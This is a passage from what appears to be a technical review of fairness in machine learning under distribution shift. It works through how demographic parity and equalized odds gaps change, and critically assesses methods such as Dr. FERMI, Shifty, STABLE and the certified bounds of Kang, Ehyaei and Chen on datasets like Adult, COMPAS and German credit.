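Random noise also differs from most real changes because it is independent across features. When a factory closes, income falls while unemployment and poverty rise, and all these changes may push a prediction in the same direction. Suppose a model adds up 100 features with a weight of 0.1 each. Independent noise of 0.03 in each feature changes the total by about 0.03, because most of the errors cancel. Moving all the features by 0.03 in the same direction changes the total by 0.3.

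Noise can still open a gap if one group has more records close to the decision threshold, where a small change is enough to reverse a prediction. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* gives a condition that makes this more precise. A model has a small demographic parity gap on the target if its gap on the source is small and its predictions change little within each group. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the changes in the two groups' rates of positive predictions, then

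$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP},t}\le \Delta_{\mathrm{DP},s}+d_0+d_1.$$

Tiny noise usually keeps both $d_0$ and $d_1$ small, so almost any model that was fair to begin with will pass such a test. The test is most useful for detecting unusually fragile models.

In their other tabular experiment, Wang and colleagues used a real difference between datasets. They trained on Adult, with sex as the attribute, and tested on census data from 2014 and 2015. The gaps are again sums, in percentage points.

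| Method | Adult | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 8.25 | 10.16 or 12.35 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 13.95 | 14.80 |
| Curvature matching | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 |

The 2022 paper gives two values for adversarial debiasing in 2015, 12.35 in one table and 10.16 in another. The lower value is probably correct, because Wang and colleagues write that curvature matching was 1.96 points better than adversarial debiasing that year, which is the difference between 10.16 and curvature matching's 8.20. The journal version keeps that statement.

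LAFTR's gap rose by 2.8 points between Adult and the 2015 census data, less than it rose under uniform noise on Communities and Crime. But the smaller increase matters much more for judging the method, because it removed the entire 3.5-point advantage that LAFTR had over ordinary training on Adult. On Communities and Crime, LAFTR still had a 32-point advantage after the uniform noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained with LAFTR and adversarial debiasing became almost as unfair as an ordinary model on the newer data. This is true of LAFTR, but adversarial debiasing kept about half of its advantage if 10.16 is the right figure. The methods that had reduced the gap on Adult became less effective on the newer data, while the ordinary model's own gap fell slightly. The income label also has a different meaning in the newer data, so this result does not isolate a change in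 the features.

### Choosing features from a causal graph

Singh and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables influence others and which may change between source and target. Their method selects features that meet two conditions. Given those features, the label must have the same distribution in the source and target. For equalized odds, the features must also have the same distribution in the source and target within each combination of group and label. A model can then learn from source data to predict the label and satisfy the fairness constraint, and the constraint will still hold on the target.

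Singh and colleagues tested this on about 24,000 hospital patients, predicting acute kidney injury. They removed about half of the women from the source data and deleted a blood test from half of the target records. The deletion imitates a hospital that orders the blood test less often, so it has a clear real-world meaning, unlike the noise in Communities and Crime. A model that left out the blood test and included a fairness constraint reduced the fairness violation by 47%, while the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure of predictive performance, fell by 0.8%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment partly measures how well each model handles missing values.

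The approach would not help with principal-component sampling. Every feature that contributes to the component can change its distribution within the group-label cells, which breaks the condition for equalized odds. Leaving out all those features would generally break the condition on the label instead, because selection depends on them and they help predict the label. The method would then return no solution, which may be the right result for a lender whose new applicants differ from its old ones in nearly every column. But the lender would have to know about the change in advance, because it cannot check the conditions for equalized odds without labels from the target.

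## Shifts in the proportions of groups and labels

With two groups and a yes-or-no label, every record belongs to one of four group-label cells, such as women who repay. Sometimes the source and target differ only in the proportions of these cells, so $P(A,Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid A,Y)$ stays the same. The oversampling of bad credits in German credit is one example, and strict demographic shifts and most constructed dependence shifts also have this form. The effect of such a shift on a fixed classifier can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

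### The effect on each gap

Let $T_a$ and $F_a$ be the true and false positive rates of a fixed classifier in group $a$. Each is an average over people with the same group and label, so it does not depend on how many such people there are. The equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps therefore stay the same, apart from sampling error, when only the proportions of groups and labels change.

The demographic parity gap can change, because it compares rates that mix two cells. If $b_a$ is the base rate of group $a$, its rate of positive predictions is

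$$r_a=T_a\,b_a+F_a\,(1-b_a).$$

Suppose a lender's rule approves 80% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would default, in both groups. Then the approval rate in group $a$ is $r_a=0.4+0.4\,b_a$, where $b_a$ is the group's base rate of repayment, and the demographic parity gap is 0.4 times the difference in base rates.

| Base rate, group 0 | Base rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
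|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.660 | 0.688 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.600 | 0.688 | 0.088 | 0 |

The gap triples although the lender treats the people in every cell exactly as before. When the groups' error rates also differ, the difference in approval rates has three parts:

$$r_1-r_0=b_1(T_1-T_0)+(1-b_1)(F_1-F_0)+(T_0-F_0)(b_1-b_0).$$

When two groups have different base rates, a classifier can reach demographic parity only if its error rates also differ between the groups in a way that cancels the effect of the base rates.

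Such a classifier can therefore lose parity when the base rates become more equal. Suppose the base rates are 0.50 and 0.72, and the lender reaches parity by raising both of group 0's rates by 8.8 points, to $T_0=0.888$ and $F_0=0.488$. Both groups then have an approval rate of 68.8%. If group 0's base rate later rises to 0.72, its approval rate rises to 77.6%, which is 8.8 points above the other group's. The original rule would have produced no gap in the new population.

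### Changes in group shares alone

A strict demographic shift leaves $r_0$, $r_1$ and all three gaps of a fixed classifier unchanged, and changes only overall figures such as the total approval rate. Demographic shift can still matter for fairness in two situations.

Retraining can change all three gaps because the classifier is no longer fixed. If a group's share of the training data falls from 50% to 10%, its errors count for a fifth as much in the average loss, and the new model will fit the larger group more closely.

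A shift in a second attribute can also change a fairness gap. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, a rule approves 80% of older women, 60% of younger women, and 70% of men of any age. If half of these applicants in each sex are older, the true positive rate is 70% for both sexes. If the older share rises to 80% in both sexes, the rate for women rises to 76% and the rate for men stays at 70%, so the shift in age raises the equal opportunity gap between the sexes from zero to 6 percentage points.

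Some measures of unfairness also depend on group shares by definition. Roh and colleagues compare each group's positive rate with the overall rate and report the larger difference. For the lender with approval rates of 60% and 68.8%, this measure is 0.044 if the groups are equally large and 0.079 if one group makes up 90% of applicants, although the difference between the two groups' rates is 0.088 in both cases.

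### High-income women in Adult

In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) trained models on Adult, where women make up 15.03% of high earners. They made two test sets by undersampling or oversampling high-income women, which changed the size of only one cell (combination of sex and income). The first row below gives their figures. The other rows are calculated from the cell sizes, taking 24% of all records as high earners.

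| | Original data | Fewer high-income women | More high-income women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among high earners | 15.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Base rate of women | 10.9% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Base rate of men | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Women among all records | 33.1% | 32.2% | 34.1% |
| High earners among all records | 24.0% | 23.0% | 25.1% |

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn describe this as a mixture of demographic and label shift, but the overall shares of women and high earners change by only about one percentage point. The main change is in the association between sex and income, so the shift is closer to a dependence shift.

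The shift is also mild. Women's base rate changes by less than 4 points, and a fixed classifier's positive rate for women changes by that amount times $T-F$. If $T-F$ is 0.5 for women, the demographic parity gap changes by about 2 points.

Their method, Dr. FERMI, adds a fairness penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures how strongly the predictions depend on the group, and assumes that this dependence may be stronger in the target than in the source. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, one version of the penalty simplifies to

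$$\lambda\,(|\phi|+\varepsilon)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between prediction and group in the training data, $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for a shift, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the allowance, the penalty is $\lambda\phi^2$, which hardly changes once the correlation is small, so the model gains little by reducing it further. The allowance keeps up the pressure all the way to zero.

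On both altered test sets, either Dr. FERMI or a variant that also protects accuracy against shift had the smallest demographic parity gap at any given accuracy. Because the shift is so mild, this may mainly reflect a better trade-off between accuracy and parity rather than robustness. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also prove that for any shift and any chosen level, some choice of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ keeps the gap on the target below that level. But the theorem does not limit the loss of accuracy, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap on any target.

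A harder test of Dr. FERMI used ACSIncome, training on California and testing on all 50 states, with four groups defined by race and sex. Every method was tuned to an equal opportunity gap of 0.02 on the training data. Across the states, the average gap was 0.051 for FERMI, the earlier method that makes no allowance for distribution shift, and 0.035 for the best version of Dr. FERMI, whose accuracy was half a percentage point lower. If the states had differed only in the proportions of each combination of group and label, the gap would have stayed near 0.02. Most of the increase must therefore come from differences within those combinations, which resampling the Adult dataset cannot reproduce.

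### Changes in the link between group and label

Roh and colleagues study what a dependence shift does to methods that enforce fairness during training.

They first prove a limit on what any classifier can achieve. If its demographic parity gap and both of its error-rate gaps are at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|b_1-b_0|\,|T_0-F_0|\le 2\varepsilon.$$

This follows from the three-part formula above, since the base-rate part cannot exceed the demographic parity gap plus the larger error-rate gap. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.72 and $T_0-F_0=0.4$, at least one of these two gaps must be 0.044 or more. The limit loosens when the base rates move closer together, so a model trained under the old limit may be less fair and less accurate than it could be.

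One remedy is to resample the training data before applying an existing fairness method. The new number of records for each combination of group and label is chosen to match the target's difference in base rates while staying as close as possible to the original number. This requires knowing the groups and labels of some target records, but not their features.

If the sizes of all four target cells are known, importance weighting by cell gives a simpler and exact correction. In the earlier example of a lender with equal numbers of men and women, the repayment rate went from 80% for men and 60% for women to 70% for both. Men who repay get a weight of $0.35/0.40=0.875$, and men who default get $0.15/0.10=1.5$. For women, the weights are 1.17 and 0.75. The target records that Roh and colleagues use to estimate the difference in base rates could also be used to estimate these weights.

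In their COMPAS experiment, the sensitive attribute was sex, and the difference in base rates between men and women was half as large in the test set as in the training data. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over five runs, of their demographic parity measure, which compares each group's rate with the overall rate. The middle column shows results for reweighing, an older method that removes the association between group and label from the training data.

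| Fairness method | Original training data | Association removed | Association matched to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraints | 0.050 ± 0.021 | 0.068 ± 0.039 | 0.037 ± 0.021 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.054 ± 0.015 | 0.092 ± 0.022 | 0.045 ± 0.008 |
| FairBatch | 0.038 ± 0.013 | 0.094 ± 0.016 | 0.027 ± 0.001 |

Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.129, so every fairness method still helped after the shift. Matching the target improved all three methods, but by no more than about one standard deviation. When the methods had to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, matching clearly helped FairBatch (from 0.187 to 0.130), while adversarial debiasing got slightly worse (from 0.111 to 0.117).

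Removing the association entirely made all three methods less fair on the target. This fits the formula for $r_a$, because a classifier that reaches parity on data with equal base rates has a gap wherever the base rates differ, as they still did in this target.

According to *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, dependence shift is easy to handle when the association is stronger in the source than in the target, but a classifier may fail when it is weaker. For a fixed classifier, the direction matters less than this suggests. For the lender that reached parity at 0.50 and 0.72, a 10-point rise or fall in group 0's base rate opens a 4-point gap.

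Roh and colleagues also trained on Adult and tested on ACSIncome, using 1,000 target records to estimate the difference in base rates between the sexes in ACSIncome. The estimate was 0.140 and the true value 0.147, and their method did better than the same fairness methods without resampling. The estimate was closer than is typical for a sample of this size, where the error is usually about 0.03. An error that size would be large relative to the shift, which was only about 0.05, since the difference in the full Adult data is about 0.20. In a synthetic test, however, the method improved fairness even when the assumed association was moderately wrong.

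### Shifty and its option to return nothing

Giguere and colleagues designed Shifty for demographic shifts, including shifts in a second attribute. It uses one part of the training data to find a candidate model. On the rest, it calculates an upper bound on how unfair the candidate could be after the shift, at a confidence level the user chooses. If the user knows the target's group proportions, Shifty reweights the records to match them. Otherwise, the user gives a range for each proportion, and the bound has to hold across the whole range. If the bound exceeds the user's tolerance, Shifty reports that it found no solution.

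*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* tested its method on Adult and on a dataset about Brazilian students, and found that the method's models stayed fair under demographic shift, unlike those from existing methods. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments on the same datasets with slightly adjusted code, which took 80 hours of computing.

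A small tolerance requires a lot of data, even without any shift. If a candidate model gives positive predictions to exactly half of each group in the test part, the measured gap is zero, but a one-sided 95% bound on the difference falls below 0.01 only with about 13,500 test records per group. A tolerance of 0.005 requires about 54,000 per group, more than the entire Adult dataset. If the model gives positive predictions to only 1% of each group, about 540 records per group are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. On a small dataset, the models that pass a strict test therefore tend to give almost everyone the same prediction.

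### STABLE

STABLE, the method that *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* introduced, aims to keep a model's overall positive rate the same whatever the mix of groups. If group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall rate is

$$R(\pi)=r_0+\pi\,(r_1-r_0).$$

As group 1's share of the population, $\pi$, goes from 0 to 1, the model's overall rate of positive predictions changes by exactly the demographic parity gap. A model whose overall rate stays constant therefore satisfies demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the method varies group 1's share of the people with positive labels and tracks the overall true positive rate instead.

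STABLE combines simple models. It trains 30 logistic regressions, each on a copy of the data reweighted to a different group mix. To give group 1 a share $\pi$, it multiplies the weight of group 1 by $\pi/p_1$ and that of group 0 by $(1-\pi)/p_0$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the original shares. It also includes one model that always predicts the positive class and one that always predicts the negative class. In most settings, it adds 20 models trained on data with some labels deliberately reversed.

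The final prediction is a weighted average of these models' predictions. If model $k$ has loss $L_k$ and overall positive rate $R_k(\pi)$, STABLE chooses the weights $\lambda_k$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, by solving

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k L_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_k\lambda_k R_k(\pi_j)-t\Bigr)^2\le\delta.$$

Here $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ are 60 possible group shares and $t$ is a target level, normally the average prediction of an unconstrained model on the training data. This is a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Averaged over the possible shares, the squared distance from $t$ is

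$$\bigl(\text{average rate}-t\bigr)^2+(r_1-r_0)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi).$$

The constraint therefore limits both the fairness gap and how far the average rate can be from $t$. The researchers set $\delta=\delta_0^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$ so that the gap is at most $\delta_0$, apart from sampling error. For demographic parity on Adult and COMPAS, $\pi$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.98. With $\delta_0=0.01$, the average rate must be within about 0.003 of $t$, which is a stricter limit than the one on the gap.

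To simulate deployment on Adult and COMPAS, the researchers reweighted the test records in the same way and left each trained model unchanged. They measured the "deployment gap", the larger distance between the overall rate and $t$ when the population consists entirely of one group or the other. Reweighting by group doesn't change either group's own rate, so the deployment gap equals the larger of $|r_0-t|$ and $|r_1-t|$ on the ordinary test set. A model that approves 20% of both groups has no demographic parity gap, but if $t$ is 25%, its deployment gap is 5 percentage points.

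STABLE had the smallest deployment gap in every setting, averaged over ten runs. This was expected, because it was the only method with a constraint that keeps the rate close to $t$. The results for accuracy and ordinary fairness gaps were mixed. STABLE beat two standard fairness methods on COMPAS, but lost more accuracy than they did when enforcing demographic parity on Adult. For equal opportunity on Adult, all methods except Shifty were within half a point of each other in accuracy.

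Shifty, in its mode for unknown shifts, had low fairness gaps but poor accuracy. Its accuracy stayed close to 50% on COMPAS and was up to 30 points below that of an unconstrained model on Adult. On these datasets, it returned no solution in as many as five of the ten runs at a given tolerance, and the averages exclude those runs. The strictest tolerance was 0.005, which is too small for a test on COMPAS to confirm that an ordinary classifier meets it. A lender may still find it more useful to learn that no model passed the test than to receive an unfair one.

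They also trained on 80,000 Californians from ACSIncome and tested on 11 other states, whose populations were between 68% and 95% white. Shifty returned a model in 59 of the 60 runs in this experiment. The results below are for demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | Average demographic parity gap | Largest deployment gap in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
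| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.403 |

In this experiment, the deployment gap uses each state's actual positive rate. Shifty's low accuracy and large deployment gap suggest that it predicted a high income for almost nobody, which would also explain its tiny demographic parity gap.

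STABLE's demographic parity gap was about five times the tolerance. A change in racial shares alone could not have caused this, because it leaves each group's positive rate unchanged. The states must also differ in their base rates or in the features of people within the cells. The equal opportunity results suggest that the features differ. STABLE's average gap on that measure was 0.022, also with a tolerance of 0.01, and different base rates would not have changed that gap. Some of the increase may be sampling error.

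## Worst-case guarantees over a set of possible shifts

A model that stays fair on one shifted dataset may be unfair on another. A fairness certificate is a proven upper bound that holds for every target distribution in a set. Kang and colleagues bound a model's loss, while Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, and Chen and colleagues bound the fairness gap itself. Each method allows different kinds of shift, so one method's set may exclude a target that another covers, no matter how large the user makes the set.

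### A bound on loss where base rates are equal

Kang and colleagues measure how far a target is from the source with the Hellinger distance $H$. If only the sizes of the group-label cells change, and cell $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the source and $q_i$ of the target, then

$$H^2=1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For example, the distance between the German credit table and one with equal numbers in all four cells is 0.20.

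The certificate is an upper bound on the model's average loss on any target within a chosen radius $\rho$ in which both groups have the same base rate. Kang and colleagues require equal base rates because a classifier can then satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly at the same time. They also reason that a model trained on biased data that has learned the bias should do badly on a population without it.

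In what they call sensitive shifting, only the cell proportions change. Equal base rates mean that group and label are independent, so each cell's share of the target is the group's share $k_a$ times the label's share $r_y$. Let $p_{a,y}$ be the cell's share of the source and $E_{a,y}$ the model's average loss in it. The certificate is the solution of

$$\max_{k,r}\ \sum_{a,y}k_a r_y E_{a,y}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a,y}\sqrt{p_{a,y}\,k_a r_y}\ \ge\ 1-\rho^2,$$

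where the $k_a$ and the $r_y$ are non-negative and each add up to 1. The calculation needs only four average losses and four proportions, so it works for any model.

The objective in this problem multiplies $k_a$ by $r_y$, so in general it is not concave, even though the constraints define a convex region. Kang and colleagues describe the problem as convex and call the objective linear in their proof, but a standard solver could stop at a local maximum and return a number below the true worst case, which would not be a valid certificate. With two groups and two labels, this is easy to avoid because only two numbers are free, so a fine grid search will find the maximum.

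### The distance to equal base rates

If the radius is too small, no target in range has equal base rates and there is no certificate. The smallest workable radius follows from the four cell shares. Write

$$d=\sqrt{p_{0,0}\,p_{1,1}}-\sqrt{p_{0,1}\,p_{1,0}},\qquad \rho_{\min}^2=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\sqrt{1-4d^2}\Bigr)}.$$

When the base rates are already equal, $d$ is zero. For small differences, $\rho_{\min}$ is about $|d|/\sqrt2$.

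German credit has 499 good and 191 bad credits in the conventional "male" group, and 201 and 109 in the "female" group. These counts give $d\approx0.037$ and $\rho_{\min}\approx0.026$. The nearest table with equal base rates has about 484 and 207 credits in the "male" group, and 217 and 93 in the "female" group, so each cell differs by about 16 records.

| Data and groups | Smallest radius with a certificate |
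|---|---|
| German credit, conventional "male" and "female" | 0.026 |
| German credit, actual sex | 0.0008 |
| German credit, age split at 25 | 0.044 |
| Adult, sex | 0.08 |
| Communities and Crime, crime cut at 0.7, Black share at 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Communities and Crime, crime cut at the median, Black share at 0.06 | about 0.16 |

The last row uses the base rates estimated earlier, 71% and 27%. Kang and colleagues also split the crime rate at the median but do not report their cutoff for race, so the figure for their groups may differ. On German credit they use sex as the attribute, so most of the 0.026 comes from the miscoded column.

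### Loss and fairness gaps

The certificate bounds the average loss over everyone, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the groups. The two invented models below have the same error rate on German credit. Model A makes more mistakes on bad credits than on good ones, but treats both groups identically. Model B makes more mistakes in the "female" group.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on good credits, "male" and "female" | 15% and 15% | 23.9% and 33.9% |
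| Error on bad credits, "male" and "female" | 55% and 55% | 23.9% and 33.9% |
| Error on the table as it stands | 27% | 27% |
| Equalized odds gap (maximum) | 0 | 10 points |
| Certificate at radius 0.1 | 32% | 28% |

Model A gets the worse certificate although it has no equalized odds gap. Its errors fall on bad credits, whose share can rise from 30% to 43% within a radius of 0.1. Model B gets a better certificate because the "female" share can only rise from 31% to 44% and the difference in error between the groups is small. Someone who used the certificate to choose the fairer model would choose wrongly here.

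Kang and colleagues prove that if the base rates are equal and the error rate in every cell of the target is at most $\varepsilon$, then the demographic parity gap and the gaps in true and false positive rates are also at most $\varepsilon$. Bounding the error in every cell is a stronger condition than bounding the overall error, because a small cell can have a high error rate without adding much to the average. For Model A, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.55, although the model's gaps are all zero on any target that the certificate covers.

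Under sensitive shifting of any radius, the equalized odds gap stays the same, and with equal base rates the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the larger of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. A researcher who wants to know these gaps therefore does not need the certificate.

### When the features change too

In general shifting, the distribution of features within each cell can also change. Kang and colleagues first bound how much the loss can rise within a cell. They then divide the possible values of $k_a$ and $r_y$ into intervals of width 0.005, solve a convex problem for each combination of intervals, and keep the largest result. This requires a loss with a known maximum, such as the error rate.

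For a classifier with error rate $E$, their bound for a single distribution simplifies to

$$\sin^2\!\bigl(\arcsin\sqrt{E}+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\bigr),$$

until it reaches 1. The worst case is a population with more of exactly those people whom the model gets wrong.

Kang and colleagues report certificates for Adult for a trained model and for a hypothetical one whose error rate is 14.8% in all four cells. The last row below uses the formula with that error rate, without requiring equal base rates.

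| Upper bound on the error rate at radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only proportions change, trained model | 18.2% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 39.7% |
| Only proportions change, equal errors | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Features change too, trained model | 27.4% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
| Features change too, equal errors | 26.6% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
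| Features change too, any base rates | 26.1% | 39.4% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 80.8% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the certificates reflect how fair a model is, which is plausible when only proportions change, at least when comparing with a model whose errors are equal in every cell. When features change too, the two models differ by less than one percentage point. The certificates are also higher than the simple bound in the last row, which covers more targets and ignores the groups. The method must therefore lose some precision, probably when it rounds the proportions to the edges of each interval. On Adult, the general certificate is essentially a bound on error under any nearby shift.

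Bounding the fairness gaps under general shifting requires a bound for each cell, and the whole shift may fall on a single small cell. If the cell proportions in German credit stay the same, a distance of 0.1 for the whole table allows a distance of $0.1/\sqrt{0.109}\approx0.30$ within the smallest cell. An error rate of 30% in that cell could then rise to 72%.

### The cost of small cells

The calculations so far treat the losses and proportions as exact. To allow for sampling error, Kang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a cell has $n$ records, the true average is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

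$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one. At 95% confidence, the 109 bad credits in the "female" group give a margin of 0.13 either way. An observed error rate of 55% in this cell would enter the certificate as 68%.

The certificate uses eight such intervals, four for losses and four for proportions. For all eight to hold together with 95% confidence, the margin in this cell must widen to 0.16. Kang and colleagues report using 90% confidence intervals. If they mean each interval separately, their theorem guarantees only 20% confidence for the whole certificate. They also describe estimating the losses from the training data, but Hoeffding's inequality requires records that were not used to fit the model. In a test set with 30% of the table, the smallest cell has about 33 records, and the margin for a single 95% interval is 0.24.

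Uncertainty in the proportions removes the minimum radius of 0.026. With 1,000 records, each cell share has a margin of about 0.04, and changing each share by only 0.016 is enough to equalize the base rates, so the source itself might have equal base rates.

### Tests on generated distributions

Kang and colleagues tested the certificates on Adult, COMPAS, Heritage Health, Law School, Communities and Crime, and German credit. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units on each dataset, without a fairness method. For sensitive shifting, they generated 30,000 target distributions per dataset by drawing a group share and a label share at random between 0 and 1, then sampling records from each combination of group and label in the resulting proportions. For general shifting, they also mixed in records with altered features.

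The loss on each target was plotted against its distance from the source and compared with the certificate. The certificate was close to the highest losses when only proportions changed, but looser when features changed too. An appendix shows the results for Communities and Crime and German credit as plots without numbers, so the exact certificates for these datasets can't be determined from them.

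The close fit under sensitive shifting is more a check of the arithmetic than evidence about deployment, because the targets reuse the same records in new proportions and their losses must follow the formula apart from sampling error. Most targets are also far from the source. On German credit, only about 5% of randomly drawn proportions lie within a distance of 0.1 from the source. The samples can also be small, since a target with equal cells can have at most 436 records before the smallest cell runs out.

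Users can add conditions that exclude implausible targets. Kang and colleagues limit the difference between the two groups' shares of the population, which lowers the certificate. But the limit has to suit the data. The conventional groups in German credit make up 69% and 31% of the table, so any limit below 38 percentage points would exclude the source data's own mix of groups.

### A bound on the gap when people's features move

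Ehyaei and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records have to move for one distribution to turn into another. If $\pi$ is a way of matching source records to target records and $c$ is the cost of each move, the distance is

$$W_q(P,Q)=\Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[c(z,z')^q\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

They prefer the Wasserstein distance to measures such as the Hellinger distance because it accounts for how similar two records are. If every loan in a table grew by one mark and no new amount matched an old one, the Hellinger distance between the old and new tables would be 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance would be tiny.

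Moving a record counts as the distance between its old and new features, and changing its group or label counts as an infinite distance. The proportion of records in each group-label cell therefore stays fixed and only the features within cells change, the reverse of sensitive shifting. A classifier passes the audit at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if its fairness gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every distribution within a radius $\delta$ of the data. The definition covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

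There are infinitely many such distributions, but a duality theorem reduces the search to a single number. Let $f$ be the function whose average is the signed gap. For finite $q$,

$$\sup_{W_q(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\delta^q+\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sup_{x'}\bigl(f(x',A,Y)-\lambda\,d(X,x')^q\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. For a given $\lambda$, the worst shift moves a record only if a small enough movement takes it across the decision boundary. It moves refused people in one group just far enough to be approved, and approved people in the other group just far enough to be refused.

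The estimator, DRUNE, first finds each record's distance to the decision boundary. It then moves records across the boundary within a total budget of $N\delta^q$, starting with those that widen the gap most relative to the budget they use. Moving a record in a small cell has a larger effect on the gap because it changes that cell's rate more. The algorithm runs once in each direction to cover both signs of the gap.

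On German credit, with $q=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the squared distances that the records move can sum to at most $1{,}000\times0.01^2=0.1$. If ten refused bad credits in the "female" group each lie 0.1 from the decision boundary, moving each one adds 0.01 to the sum, so all ten can cross. The group's false positive rate then rises by 9.2 points. Ten crossings in the "male" group would change its rate by only 5.2 points. With $q=\infty$, no record may move further than $\delta$, so none of the ten could cross.

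The worst-case gap also depends on how many people are close to the boundary. If no one is within some fixed distance of it on either side, the gap increases by at most an amount proportional to $\delta^q$. If people lie right up to the boundary, Ehyaei and colleagues show that the increase is at least of order $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$. With $q=2$, making the radius $\delta$ ten times smaller reduces this lower bound by a factor of only about 4.6.

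### Resampling and the guarantee for new data

To show how unstable fairness measures are, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from each of eight datasets, including Adult, Law School, MEPS and HELOC, a table of home equity credit applications. They did not use German credit or Communities and Crime. In one version they trained a new model on each sample, and in the other they trained one model and measured it on every sample. The fairness gaps varied widely in both versions, especially on HELOC.

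Some of the variation in a measured fairness gap is ordinary sampling error. If a fixed model approves half of the people in each of two groups of 500, the measured demographic parity gap will vary by about 6 points either way at 95% confidence. A standard confidence interval would account for that without a set of shifted distributions.

In another experiment, they repeatedly trained a support vector machine on 1,000 HELOC records and compared the gap on the sample, the worst-case gap from DRUNE, and the gap on the full dataset. The worst case was usually larger than the gap on the full dataset, as an upper bound should be, but they do not say how often it was smaller. The main text gives a radius of 0.01 and 10,000 repetitions, while an appendix table lists 0.001 and 1,000.

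Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the worst case calculated from a sample is an upper bound on the gap in the population. The theorem requires a radius larger than $\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ depends on the family of classifiers. By the formula in the appendix, $\alpha$ is well over 100 for any family with at least two different classifiers. A radius of 0.01 therefore requires more than 100 million records, so the theorem does not cover the HELOC experiment.

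A random sample almost never has exactly the same cell proportions as the population. Because changing a record's group or label counts as an infinite distance, the population then falls outside the set at any radius. This matters little for equalized odds, which compares people within cells, but an audit of demographic parity would need a separate allowance for differences in the proportions.

### Bounds on how much a gap can grow

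Chen and colleagues start from the gap on the source and bound how much it can grow. For demographic parity under covariate shift, let $\omega_a(x)$ be the ratio of the target density to the source density of features $x$ in group $a$, and let $r_a$ be the group's rate of positive predictions on the source. Then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP},t}\le\Delta_{\mathrm{DP},s}+\sum_a\sqrt{r_a(1-r_a)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\omega_a)}.$$

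A group's rate changes by the covariance between the density ratio and the prediction, which is at most the product of their standard deviations.

The bound is tight in the earlier example of falling wages. Among younger applicants, the density ratio was 1.4 for low incomes and 0.6 for high ones, so its variance was 0.16. The lender approved half of them, which gives $\sqrt{0.25\times0.16}=0.20$. Nothing changed for older applicants, so they add nothing to the bound. The bound on the new gap is therefore 0.20, which equals the gap that appeared.

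When only the base rates change, the bound for demographic parity is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP},t}\le\Delta_{\mathrm{DP},s}+\sum_a B_a\,|T_a-F_a|,$$

where $B_a$ is the largest possible change in group $a$'s base rate, and $T_a$ and $F_a$ are its true and false positive rates. The bound ignores the direction of each change. If both base rates rise by 10 points and $T_a-F_a$ is 0.4 in both groups, the bound allows the gap to grow by 8 points, but it does not grow at all.

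Chen and colleagues compared these bounds with real shifts in census records of about 1.6 million people, using classifiers that predicted income with a separate threshold for each sex. They first tested which columns had shifted. Race and three other features had shifted much more than the label between states, so they applied the covariate shift bound. Within a state, the label had shifted more between 2014 and 2018, so they used the other bound.

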